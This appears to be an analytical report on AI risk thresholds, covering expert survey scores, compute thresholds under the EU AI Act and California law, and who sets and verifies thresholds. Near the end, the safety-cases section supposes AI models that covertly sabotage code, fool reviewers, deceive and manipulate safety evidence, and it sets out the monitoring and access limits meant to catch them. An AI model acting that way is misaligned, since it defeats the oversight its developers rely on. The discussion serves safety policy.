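The survey offered four possible bases for a risk threshold, and three received almost identical support: expert opinion (M = 0.63), thresholds from other industries (M = 0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (M = 0.59). The experts were neutral about revealed preferences (M = −0.02), which are the risks people seem to accept in everyday activities such as driving. One problem with using revealed preferences is that drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the system.

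Copying another industry's limit is simplest for the risk to a single person, because many regulators use the same limit of one in a million per year. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, however, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million per year, in British limits on transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, in Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. An AI regulator borrowing a number would have to choose between figures that differ by a factor of 100,000. The experts also thought that AI's unique challenges might make other industries' thresholds inapplicable (M = 0.82).

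Few regulators have used systematic cost-benefit analysis, but shipping regulators have. They calculated how much benefit aviation produces for each expected death, using company revenue to measure the benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because the developer's revenue may not reflect the enormous benefit to society of a fundamental scientific advance.

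Expert opinion is the easiest to obtain. CFG's *AI risk thresholds*, the Centre for Future Generations' recommendations for the Paris summit, proposes that experts agree on interim thresholds where data are scarce, as they have done in radiology and food safety. But its suggested interim thresholds combine dangerous capabilities with a limit on training compute. These may be sensible, but they aren't risk thresholds in the strict sense, and they leave open how much harm is tolerable.

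### Nuclear power was new once

One consultation participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability" of harm. Participants in a session at the Paris summit, who included representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries, raised similar doubts. According to the OECD, they pointed out that frontier AI systems are new, constantly changing, and usable for almost anything. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

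The history gives this reply some support. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale attempt to calculate the chance of catastrophe in a complex engineered system from the chances of smaller events. Its analysts could do this without a long record of disasters. In a simplified example with invented numbers, if a cooling pump and its backup each fail once in 100 uses, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 uses.

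However, engineers can test pumps, and they know fairly well how a reactor can fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that neither the failures of general-purpose AI nor the settings in which it is used can be specified so clearly. Unlike a pump failure, misuse also involves people who change their plans when a defence works.

So the novelty of AI is a fairly weak objection. The lack of measurable parts is a stronger one, though its strength depends on the danger. Analysts can count cybercrime's victims, police records and known methods of attack, but they have almost nothing to count for an AI system that escapes human control.

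### Attempts to calculate the risk

Researchers have made the most detailed calculations for cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack. Each model estimates a yearly loss from four quantities:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

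Suppose 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $50,000 (invented figures). The expected loss is $1 million a year. If AI raises the number of attackers to 120, the attempts per attacker to 12 and the success rate to 3%, the loss rises to $2.16 million. None of the changes is dramatic, but together they more than double the harm. A capability threshold based only on the success rate would miss part of the increase.

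To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues showed cybersecurity experts tasks from two tests of hacking ability. The experts judged how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could complete a given task. Of the 43 experts approached, nine took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each expert had to make 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, then revise them after a group discussion. For the other scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

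The imaginary experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and their estimates of the total increase in risk could differ from the human ones by more than a factor of ten. These real estimates show the same problem as the invented cyberattack example. The human experts also made mistakes. One estimated that a quantity would be a third as large for attackers with AI as for attackers without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting figure.

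In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss. In the other two it reduced the loss, partly because the imaginary experts gave narrower ranges than the original data, which left out some of the most expensive outcomes. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They see publishing the numbers as a way to help experts find exactly where they disagree, which is a reasonable answer to the participant who thought nobody could agree on the probability. For example, two people who disagree about the total may find that they differ only on how many criminals would try.

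The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes how to combine such estimates into a yearly probability of at least one successful incident and its expected impact. A regulator could compare these directly with a risk threshold. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), co-written by Anna Katariina Wisakanto, who took part in the consultation, adapts methods from the nuclear industry. Assessors place each risk in a band and record their assumptions, rather than calculate a single probability. Bands may suit the available evidence better. The experts in 2024 only moderately supported numerical thresholds, even with ranges allowed (M = 0.62), and 32.2% of them gave the neutral answer, the highest neutral share for any statement.

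By September 2026, after a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues still found no consensus on what counts as the best available risk modelling. Three of them, including Malcolm Murray, had also worked on the cybercrime models, so this assessment comes partly from people who want quantitative methods to succeed.

### Acceptable risk in the EU's Code of Practice

European rules now require the largest developers to do something close to this work. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by other means. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was to begin enforcing them a year later.

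The Code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to model each systemic risk and estimate its probability and severity. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that this goes further than usual company practice, which relies on comparing test results with capability thresholds. A company may give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, but it may also just call the probability "unlikely" and the impact "high".

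To decide whether a risk is acceptable, signatories normally define tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the current model hasn't reached. Signatories can add risk estimates to the definition but don't have to. They must also explain why their tiers keep the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for problems such as inadequate testing or safeguards that people can get around. If the risk isn't acceptable, a signatory can't go ahead until it has added safeguards and assessed the model again.

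This resembles the approach that Koessler and colleagues recommended, since companies estimate risk but base their decisions mainly on capabilities. It lacks the first step of that approach, which is to state how much harm is tolerable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies set the acceptable level themselves but must do so in advance, which should stop them from relaxing it just before a release.

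How much a company achieves by setting a threshold before it builds a model depends on how precisely it words the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance. The developer had ruled out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the term, and one of its thresholds referred to "additional expected harm at severe scale". With wording like this, the company can still decide later what counts as severe. The paper recommends setting a maximum probability and severity for each type of risk.

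The Code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term. Specialists disagree about what qualifies, so an official who doubts a company's estimate has little to compare it with.

### Limits on use and reach

A regulator could instead look at how people use a system. Fourteen consultation participants suggested thresholds based on deployment context and user reach, while thirteen discussed the probability and severity of harm. The experts agreed that some thresholds should depend on factors such as the number and type of users, the deployment context or how a developer releases a model (M = 0.94).

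One participant proposed sorting AI systems by intended use so that each area could have its own rules. The AI Act's rules on hiring already work like this. Eight participants recommended building on existing frameworks and standards, including laws on data protection and health records. Rules based on intended use are hard to apply to a general-purpose model because it has no single intended use. A hospital and a criminal may use the same model, and the criminal won't report what they use it for.

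Reach is a good guide to harms that grow with the number of users. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 100,000, a million conversations will produce about 10 such cases and a billion will produce about 10,000. Reach is a poor guide to the risk of a biological attack, for which one capable user may be enough. Developers also learn how many users a product has only after release, so a threshold based on reach can add duties as the product grows but can't prevent a dangerous launch.

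Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so nobody can reliably count its users, and its developer can't withdraw every copy if a problem appears. These are reasons to treat open models differently, but the survey respondents disagreed about whether to set separate thresholds for them. Private-sector respondents leaned against the idea (M = −0.417), while the others leaned in favour (M = 0.515).

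Five participants suggested thresholds on economic impact, which would be based on the value AI adds rather than the damage it does. A model that helped to develop many new medicines could cross such a threshold without hurting anyone. The threshold would therefore be more useful for deciding which systems to examine closely than for limiting what they may do.

A few other suggestions were less directly related to harm. Three participants mentioned transparency, which, like data quality, reflects how well a developer works more than how dangerous the resulting system is. One participant wanted to consider how often AI systems interact and with what effects, because interactions can produce behaviour that is hard to predict from systems trained in isolation. If thresholds applied only to individual systems, each system could stay below its limit while the group caused serious harm.

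## Should compute decide anything on its own?

Most consultation participants who took a position wanted compute thresholds to complement other kinds of threshold. The two analysts who coded the comments could classify the views of 33 of the 45 participants. Schuett and colleagues report that 26 of these favored this complementary role, three thought compute thresholds were sufficient by themselves and more objective than the alternatives, and four strongly opposed using them.

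The group of 26 is probably less united than its size suggests. In one part of the white paper, these participants argue that compute thresholds should complement other thresholds. In a later part, they claim only that governments that adopt compute thresholds should also adopt other kinds. Someone who considers compute nearly useless could accept this weaker claim, because it gives no reason to adopt compute thresholds.

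At least nine of the 25 participants who called compute an imperfect proxy for risk still wanted compute thresholds, either alone or with other thresholds. That minimum assumes that the 25 included all four opponents and all 12 participants whom the analysts couldn't place. The real number is probably much higher. One of the more favourable comments called compute thresholds "a strong, first-line regulatory policy lever", and "first-line" usually implies that other measures will follow.

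### How the experts rated the four kinds

The expert survey allows a closer comparison, because between 147 and 150 experts rated the same statement about each kind of threshold. Average ratings on whether some thresholds should take a given form were 1.13 for capability thresholds, 1.07 for risk thresholds, 1.01 for red lines and 0.28 for compute thresholds. The first three scores are too close to rank, but compute scored clearly lower.

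Each of the four statements began with "some thresholds", so the experts could agree with all of them. The low score for compute therefore means that many experts were unwilling to endorse it even as one basis among several.

They also disagreed with one another more about this statement than about any of the other 97. The standard deviation of their answers, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, was 0.97. It would be 2 if half the experts strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed, 1 if half somewhat agreed and half somewhat disagreed, and about 1.4 if the answers were spread evenly over all five options. The experts were therefore divided, but not between the two extremes. The next most divisive statement, on whether capability thresholds should determine when developers pause, had nearly the same standard deviation, 0.958.

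On average, respondents disagreed that there should be a single compute threshold (M = −0.53), but they barely favoured having at least two (M = 0.24). These two statements drew the most "I don't know" answers in the survey, 12.4% and 13.7%.

### Was the disagreement about what compute is for?

Much of the disagreement looks smaller once the purpose of a compute threshold is clear. The experts were lukewarm about compute thresholds in general, but warmer when a statement gave them a limited job:

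| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Some thresholds should be defined in terms of training compute | 0.28 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Companies that exceed a compute threshold should carry out additional risk assessments | 0.97 |
| Compute thresholds should not be used alone to determine whether a system poses unacceptable risks | 1.20 |

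It is only partly right that nearly everyone accepts compute as a reason to look more closely at a system but rejects it as a final verdict. The table makes the agreement look broader than it was.

Even a committed opponent of compute thresholds would agree that they shouldn't determine on their own whether a risk is unacceptable, and hardly anyone was proposing that they should. The EU and the United States had both used compute to decide which developers had to report or test, and neither had used it to declare a model too dangerous. The statement about additional risk assessments is conditional, so an expert who would prefer no compute thresholds could still think that a company should do more testing after crossing one.

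The statement about further scrutiny is a better test. Its score of 0.68 is unremarkable for this survey, but it is hard to reconcile with the general statement's 0.28. Regulators can't use compute thresholds to select systems unless some thresholds are defined by compute, so anyone who agreed with the statement about scrutiny should also have agreed with the general one. Perhaps naming a purpose made compute more acceptable. Some experts may also have read the statement as describing what compute thresholds should do if they must exist.

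The reading also leaves out objections to using compute even as a filter. One consultation participant wrote that the ease of gaming compute thresholds "raises critical questions about their suitability". If developers can easily stay below a threshold, it doesn't work for selecting models or for judging them.

Other participants doubted thresholds of every kind because of the methodological problems. Schuett and colleagues list this among the questions that divided participants, but do not say how many held this view. Combining compute with capability thresholds would not satisfy these sceptics, because they distrust both.

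### The private sector and the filter

Experts from the private sector leaned against using compute even to select systems for further scrutiny. They averaged −0.167, while the other respondents averaged 0.788. This is the largest sector difference that Schuett and colleagues report.

The printed confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.148 to −0.43, which can't be right because the difference itself, −0.955, lies outside it. The −0.148 is almost certainly a misprint for −1.48, which would put −0.955 exactly in the middle of the interval.

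Only about 25 respondents said they were from the private sector, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap is probably real. If the sectors didn't differ, about five of the 98 statements would still have 95% intervals that excluded zero by chance. The interval corrected for this is far enough from zero that chance is an unlikely explanation.

Not everyone in the private-sector group works for a company that trains frontier models. The named respondents also include people from the consulting firm PwC and from smaller businesses such as Holistic AI. Some may have known from experience how poorly compute predicts what a model can do, while others may have wanted less scrutiny. The private-sector group was also less keen than the others on companies notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, so its reluctance probably wasn't only about compute.

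The split over separate thresholds for open models (−0.417 in the private sector, 0.515 elsewhere) is harder to interpret. The statement was the third most divisive in the survey, with a standard deviation of 0.945, but it doesn't specify whether the separate thresholds should be stricter or more lenient. A respondent who worried that open models can't be withdrawn after release might want a lower threshold for them, while one who valued open research might want a higher one, and both could agree with the statement. The private-sector group seems to have preferred the same thresholds for open and closed models, but the result doesn't show who was for or against openness.

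### A filter, then an evaluation

*Training Compute Thresholds* contains the most developed version of the position most participants took. Heim and Koessler begin with a trade-off between metrics: compute is easier to measure, but model evaluations track risk more closely. They conclude that cruder metrics should trigger less burdensome and less final duties.

Under their scheme, a developer that exceeds a compute threshold must notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results, measured against capability thresholds, then determine which safeguards the developer needs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article that Heim co-wrote, likewise treats a compute threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny.

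Regulators in other fields already use easily measured filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and investigates thoroughly only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. The number of users doesn't show that a platform is harmful, but it is an easy way to decide which platforms to examine.

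Heim and Koessler allow compute to trigger a few safeguards before anyone has tested the model, such as protecting the weights during training. But they think a developer should be able to relax these precautions if the model turns out not to need them. They would also let compute alone determine more requirements when a threshold is so high that it affects only a handful of rich companies. One example is requiring the largest providers of computing power to check who their customers are.

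Suppose a developer plans a training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP in a country with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The developer knows from its plans that the model will exceed the threshold, so it notifies the regulator and sets up protection for the weights before training begins.

Once the model is trained, the developer's evaluations show that it is mediocre at hacking but can help an amateur fix failed experiments with a pathogen. So the developer must add safeguards against biological misuse, but doesn't need the most demanding ones against cyberattacks. If the tests had found nothing worrying in any area, the developer could also have relaxed some of the security around the weights. The exact amount of compute no longer matters. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would need the same safeguards if its test results were the same.

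### What the second stage can't fix

The scheme handles false positives well, because if the filter flags a harmless model, the evaluations can clear it after some unnecessary testing. But a dangerous model that falls below the filter's threshold never reaches the evaluations.

Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, and 10 of them could seriously help an attacker (invented figures). A compute threshold selects 30 models for evaluation, including 9 of the dangerous ones. The regulator avoids evaluating 170 models and misses one dangerous model, which may well be acceptable. A few years later, better training methods mean that the 30 models above the threshold include only 5 of the 10 dangerous ones. The evaluations correctly identify all 5, but their results don't show that the threshold has missed the other 5. Somebody would have to test models below the threshold to find that out.

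Using compute only as a filter doesn't settle the dispute over how well it tracks risk. A crude proxy can work as a filter, but only if the threshold is low enough to leave room for error. Heim and Koessler describe three options for setting the threshold. A threshold above the largest existing models focuses on the systems whose abilities are hardest to predict, but may miss dangerous models below it. A threshold at the level of the leading models lets governments check what developers report about them. A threshold below that level leaves a wide safety margin but burdens many developers whose models later prove harmless. In 2024, the US order took the first approach and the EU the second.

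Evaluations can also be too weak to change the result of the compute filter. If a developer must prove that its model lacks an ability to avoid further duties, and the tests are inconclusive, compute effectively determines whether those duties apply.

### The EU's rebuttable presumption

The EU had already put much of this scheme into law. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024, six weeks before the OECD's consultation opened, so the responses could not have influenced its design. Participants who wanted compute thresholds to work alongside other criteria were, to some extent, endorsing existing law.

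Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities unless the provider, the company that places the model on the market, shows otherwise. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

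The developer of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP model would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, a deadline that could easily pass before training ends. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer could argue in its notification that the model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that a provider may argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason.

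If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A provider that does nothing while waiting for an answer therefore takes a considerable risk. In the EU, compute alone can decide which company has to do the extra work and who has the burden of proof, though it doesn't decide the final outcome.

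Unlike Heim and Koessler's evaluations, the rebuttal determines only whether the model stays in the category. If it stays, its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Heim and Koessler hoped that codes of practice would make the particular safeguards depend on test results. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 largely does this through its capability tiers, so companies that follow it go through something close to both stages.

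The Act also has a remedy for dangerous models below the threshold. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include:

- the number of parameters and the quality and size of the training data
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
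- its level of autonomy and the tools it can use
- its number of registered end users
- its reach among businesses, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU

The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes this power to designate models as a complement to the compute threshold and says that an overall assessment of the criteria is required. The Commission could use it on a highly capable model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. But the provider may have no reason to notify anyone under the compute rule, so the Commission would first have to find out what the model can do. It would then have to justify the designation, whereas a provider above the threshold has to justify an exemption.

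### Other uses of compute in EU law

The Commission also uses compute to help decide what counts as a general-purpose model. Under its guidelines, a model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This figure is only indicative, so a model above it may still be too narrow to qualify, and a versatile model below it may qualify.

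Compute also matters when one company modifies another's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning had warned in April 2025 that their forecasts might undercount the models covered by the Act because companies that modify models could fall under it too. The one-third rule excludes most of these companies. It also means that a company usually won't become a provider if it uses little compute to make a model considerably more dangerous.

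The EU's position on open models is close to the one private-sector experts preferred in the survey. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from some paperwork, but not if the model has systemic risk. The same 10^25 figure applies whether or not anyone can download the weights.

### Why the figure hasn't moved

The Act requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. By late 2026 there was a strong case for doing so. The definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler take to mean the most advanced at any given time, so the figure should change as models advance. A fixed figure covers more and more models well behind the leaders. Each provider could argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced, but a procedure meant for exceptions would then become routine.

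The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 to simplify how companies and authorities apply the rules, but it did not change the compute figure. The Commission's online text, which includes the amendments, still has 10^25 FLOP and marks no change to Article 51. Bertuzzi described the issue as an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market while remaining predictable for companies.

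The Act's instructions for updating the figure are slightly confused. They list both algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as reasons to change it, but Heim and Koessler point out that more efficient chips only alter who can afford to train a model. The instructions also omit a reason that Heim and Koessler consider crucial, a better understanding of which models are risky.

The unchanged figure now has more serious consequences. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

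### Compute in American law

President Biden's executive order used compute for an even more limited purpose. Companies planning to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to tell the government, describe how they protected the weights and share the results of their safety tests. The order didn't require any tests, although a company with no results to share would have looked irresponsible. President Trump revoked it when he took office in January 2025. The Biden administration had also used the same threshold in its AI Diffusion Framework, rules issued in its final days to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI, but the Trump administration abandoned those too.

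California legislators kept a compute threshold after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed their earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, while the OECD's consultation was still open. A year later he signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike Heim and Koessler's count, this total includes operations from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

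SB 53 combines compute with company revenue, and its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that covers, among other things, the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Compute and revenue therefore determine which companies must publish a framework, and those companies choose the capability thresholds in it. This resembles the two-stage scheme, except that Heim and Koessler wanted evaluation results to inform what regulators require.

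California's law also doesn't let regulators designate a model below the compute threshold, as the Commission can. The developer of the invented model, at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, would have extra duties in the EU, but the model wouldn't be a frontier model in California, however well it could guide someone through a failed experiment. The same is true of the 2026 Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 but can only recommend changes.

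New York's legislature tried to close one of these gaps in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. The bill also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, together with a minimum training cost of $100 million, but it separately covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's output if their computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

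## Who should set thresholds, and what should happen when one is crossed?

The division of work in SB 53 resembles an option from the expert survey that would have governments set outer bounds and give high-level guidance while companies set the individual thresholds. On average, the experts neither agreed nor disagreed with that option (M = −0.03).

Schuett and colleagues report that the experts supported only one arrangement for setting thresholds, a panel of many stakeholders, including governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (M = 1.08). The experts leaned against governments acting alone (M = −0.42) and were more opposed to leaving thresholds to companies for now and to governments eventually (M = −1.03). Companies setting thresholds alone had the lowest score of all 98 statements (M = −1.43).

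A panel also includes governments and companies, so it is unclear why the experts were neutral about those two working together. They may have wanted other people involved too. In the statement's example, companies also set the individual thresholds, where a conflict of interest could do the most damage.

### Conflicts of interest

The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set was among those the experts agreed with most strongly in the survey (M = 1.54). They also agreed that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (M = 1.44).

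A company that sets its own threshold is deciding when its product becomes more expensive or is delayed. It can set the threshold high, test the model half-heartedly, or choose a low estimate of the risk, all without being dishonest. If reasonable estimates of a risk differ by a factor of 100, people who want to release a model can sincerely find the low ones more persuasive.

Governments have conflicts of interest too, since a government may want its own country's developers to stay ahead. Consultation participants also worried about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. They saw broad participation as protection against this.

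### Experts, scenarios and the public

Twelve participants in the consultation stressed expert assessment as a way to set thresholds, ten suggested scenario planning, eight suggested public consultation, and eight suggested existing frameworks and safety standards. Four proposed adaptive testing and monitoring, and two wanted companies to be formally responsible for the assessments. These suggestions are compatible, because some concern who should take part and others concern which methods to use.

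Scenario planning is close to the threat modelling that developers already do. A panel might imagine criminals using a model to shut down a hospital's computers, work out which steps the criminals couldn't manage without it, and set the threshold at the point where a model can do those steps. The method covers only the scenarios that people think of, so a varied panel could help by thinking of dangers that a company's own staff would miss.

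The survey asked separately whose input should count. Academic and research institutions scored highest (M = 1.43), followed by civil society organisations (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected by the risks (1.04). The general public came last (0.66). Academics were the largest group of respondents, which may have raised the score for academic and research institutions.

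Some participants doubted that the public, or even the people most affected, knew enough about the technology to give useful input. That worry is reasonable for technical questions, such as whether a virology test is hard enough, which few people can judge. But how much risk is tolerable is a moral question, on which machine-learning researchers have no special authority. A panel could ask the public how much harm is tolerable and leave specialists to work out which AI abilities would cause more than that.

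Nobody has specified how such a panel would choose its members or what it would do when they disagreed. Schuett and colleagues leave this to future research.

### Who should check?

The experts wanted outsiders to be able to verify thresholds (M = 1.56). They preferred accredited third parties for this (M = 1.28) over state actors (0.89) and the companies themselves (0.79). Support fell to 0.46 when the statement referred to "unaccredited or accredited third-party auditors", so accreditation seems to have mattered a lot to them.

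The fairly positive score for companies is consistent with the experts' rejection of companies as sole setters of thresholds. The statement about checking didn't include the word "solely", so a respondent could want a company to test its own model and an auditor to test it again.

The experts most wanted checks before deployment (M = 1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and whenever a developer releases a new version (1.30). They also supported checks after deployment (1.04) and, less strongly, during training (0.83). Checks after deployment make sense because users find new ways to extend what a model can do. Checks during training matter most when the danger comes from use inside the company, as with AI that speeds up AI research, because staff may use a model for months before its public release.

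### Who sets and checks thresholds in practice

In 2026 the main developers still wrote their own capability thresholds and decided whether their models had crossed them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has the chief executive and a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The two also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, an internal safety group advises, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees them.

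Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may criticise the company in the comments they publish. Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold, but it's unclear whether this triggers the requirement, because the judgment was based partly on future models and the rule refers to models that a report covers.

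Anthropic has voluntarily gone beyond the requirement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was starting to get access similar to an employee's. Evaluators with this access can follow a model through training and question staff, which outside testers normally can't. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

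None of this is the accredited verification the experts wanted. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. Accenture is a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI. It and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That would pay for a lot of testing, but it also gives the evaluator a large commercial relationship with the company it evaluates.

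Confidentiality is another obstacle, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment showed. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know that material is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of its importance.

### What should happen after a threshold is crossed?

The most common answer to the consultation's question about requirements was continuous monitoring with testing, which fifteen participants wanted. Thirteen wanted accountability and liability requirements, ten wanted detailed safeguards, and five wanted mandatory third-party evaluation through licensing or certification.

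These measures work at different times. Monitoring shows whether a system is becoming more dangerous but doesn't stop anything by itself. Liability makes a company pay for harm afterwards, which gives it a reason to be careful beforehand. That incentive is weaker when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. A licence is the strictest of the four because the company needs permission before it can go ahead.

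The survey matched responses to kinds of threshold. A dash in the table means that there was no such statement.

| What a company should do | Above a compute threshold | Above a capability threshold | Past a red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the government | 0.65 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Notify an independent public body | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Notify its board of directors | – | 1.20 | 1.38 |
| Carry out additional risk assessments | 0.97 | – | – |
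| Prepare a safety case | – | 0.97 | – |
| Add safeguards | – | 1.23 | – |
| Pause development and deployment | – | 0.83 (if it can't add adequate safeguards) | 1.27 |

Support for each response grows from left to right where the survey allows a comparison. The experts wanted a company to look more closely after crossing a compute threshold, add protection after crossing a capability threshold, and stop at a red line.

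Schuett and colleagues write in their executive summary that experts agreed companies should report crossed thresholds, but didn't agree on what else companies should do. The scores don't fit this very well, since public disclosure averaged 0.81, well below the averages for adding safeguards or pausing at a red line.

The experts slightly preferred notifying an independent public body to notifying the government, but the questionnaire's examples of independent bodies make the distinction unclear. Two of the three were the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and the US Federal Trade Commission. One consultation participant recommended notifying the board, the government and an independent public body, and gave the same two examples. That participant may have seen the questionnaire, so the comment is probably not independent support.

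Private-sector respondents leaned in favour of notifying an independent body about a capability threshold, but much less strongly (M = 0.5) than the other respondents did (M = 1.333). The others presumably wanted this because an outside body might publish the information or act on it, whereas a notice to the board stays inside the company.

The experts were also unsure who should be responsible for safeguards. They agreed that companies should have incentives to improve existing safeguards and develop new ones (M = 1.20), but gave only weak support to making companies primarily responsible for choosing and implementing them (M = 0.48). The second statement was one of the most divisive in the survey. Companies employ many of the people who know how to build safeguards, but they also pay for the safeguards, so a company that decides what counts as adequate has the same conflict of interest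 as one that sets the threshold.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Regulators require safety cases for aircraft, medical devices and defence software. The burden of proof is on the developer to show that the system is safe.

Suppose an AI company uses its own models to write much of its code, and has to argue that they won't sabotage its work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The simplest argument is that the models can't do this without being noticed. The company could support this argument by instructing a model to hide harmful code and measuring how often reviewers find it.

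That argument fails once a model can regularly fool the reviewers. The company then needs a different argument, perhaps that each model can access only part of the system, that monitoring would catch suspicious behaviour, and that tests show no tendency to deceive. Anthropic's policy describes roughly this progression. It adds that if AI does much of the research behind the safety case, the company must also consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence.

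The structure of the argument matters as much as the evidence. If a case depends on five independent steps that must all be true, and each is 95% likely, the case is only about 77% likely to hold (0.95^5). If it relies on two independent safeguards, either of which is sufficient, and each fails 5% of the time, both fail only 0.25% of the time. Writing the argument down lets a reviewer see which structure it has and question whether the safeguards are independent.

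The experts supported requiring a safety case once a model crosses a capability threshold (M = 0.97), though less than they supported adding safeguards. Anthropic now recommends that the industry rely on strong arguments rather than fixed lists of controls, which it found too rigid for future models. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, so it would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether that argument is adequate. That is close to what the experts wanted, but no third party had such authority over Anthropic's own policy.

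### Anthropic's commitment to pause

The survey's conditional pause closely resembled a commitment in Anthropic's September 2023 policy. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic kept the commitment when it revised the policy in October 2024, around the time the survey closed.

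Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) removed the company's commitment to pause, mainly because of a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic wrote that this situation hadn't yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

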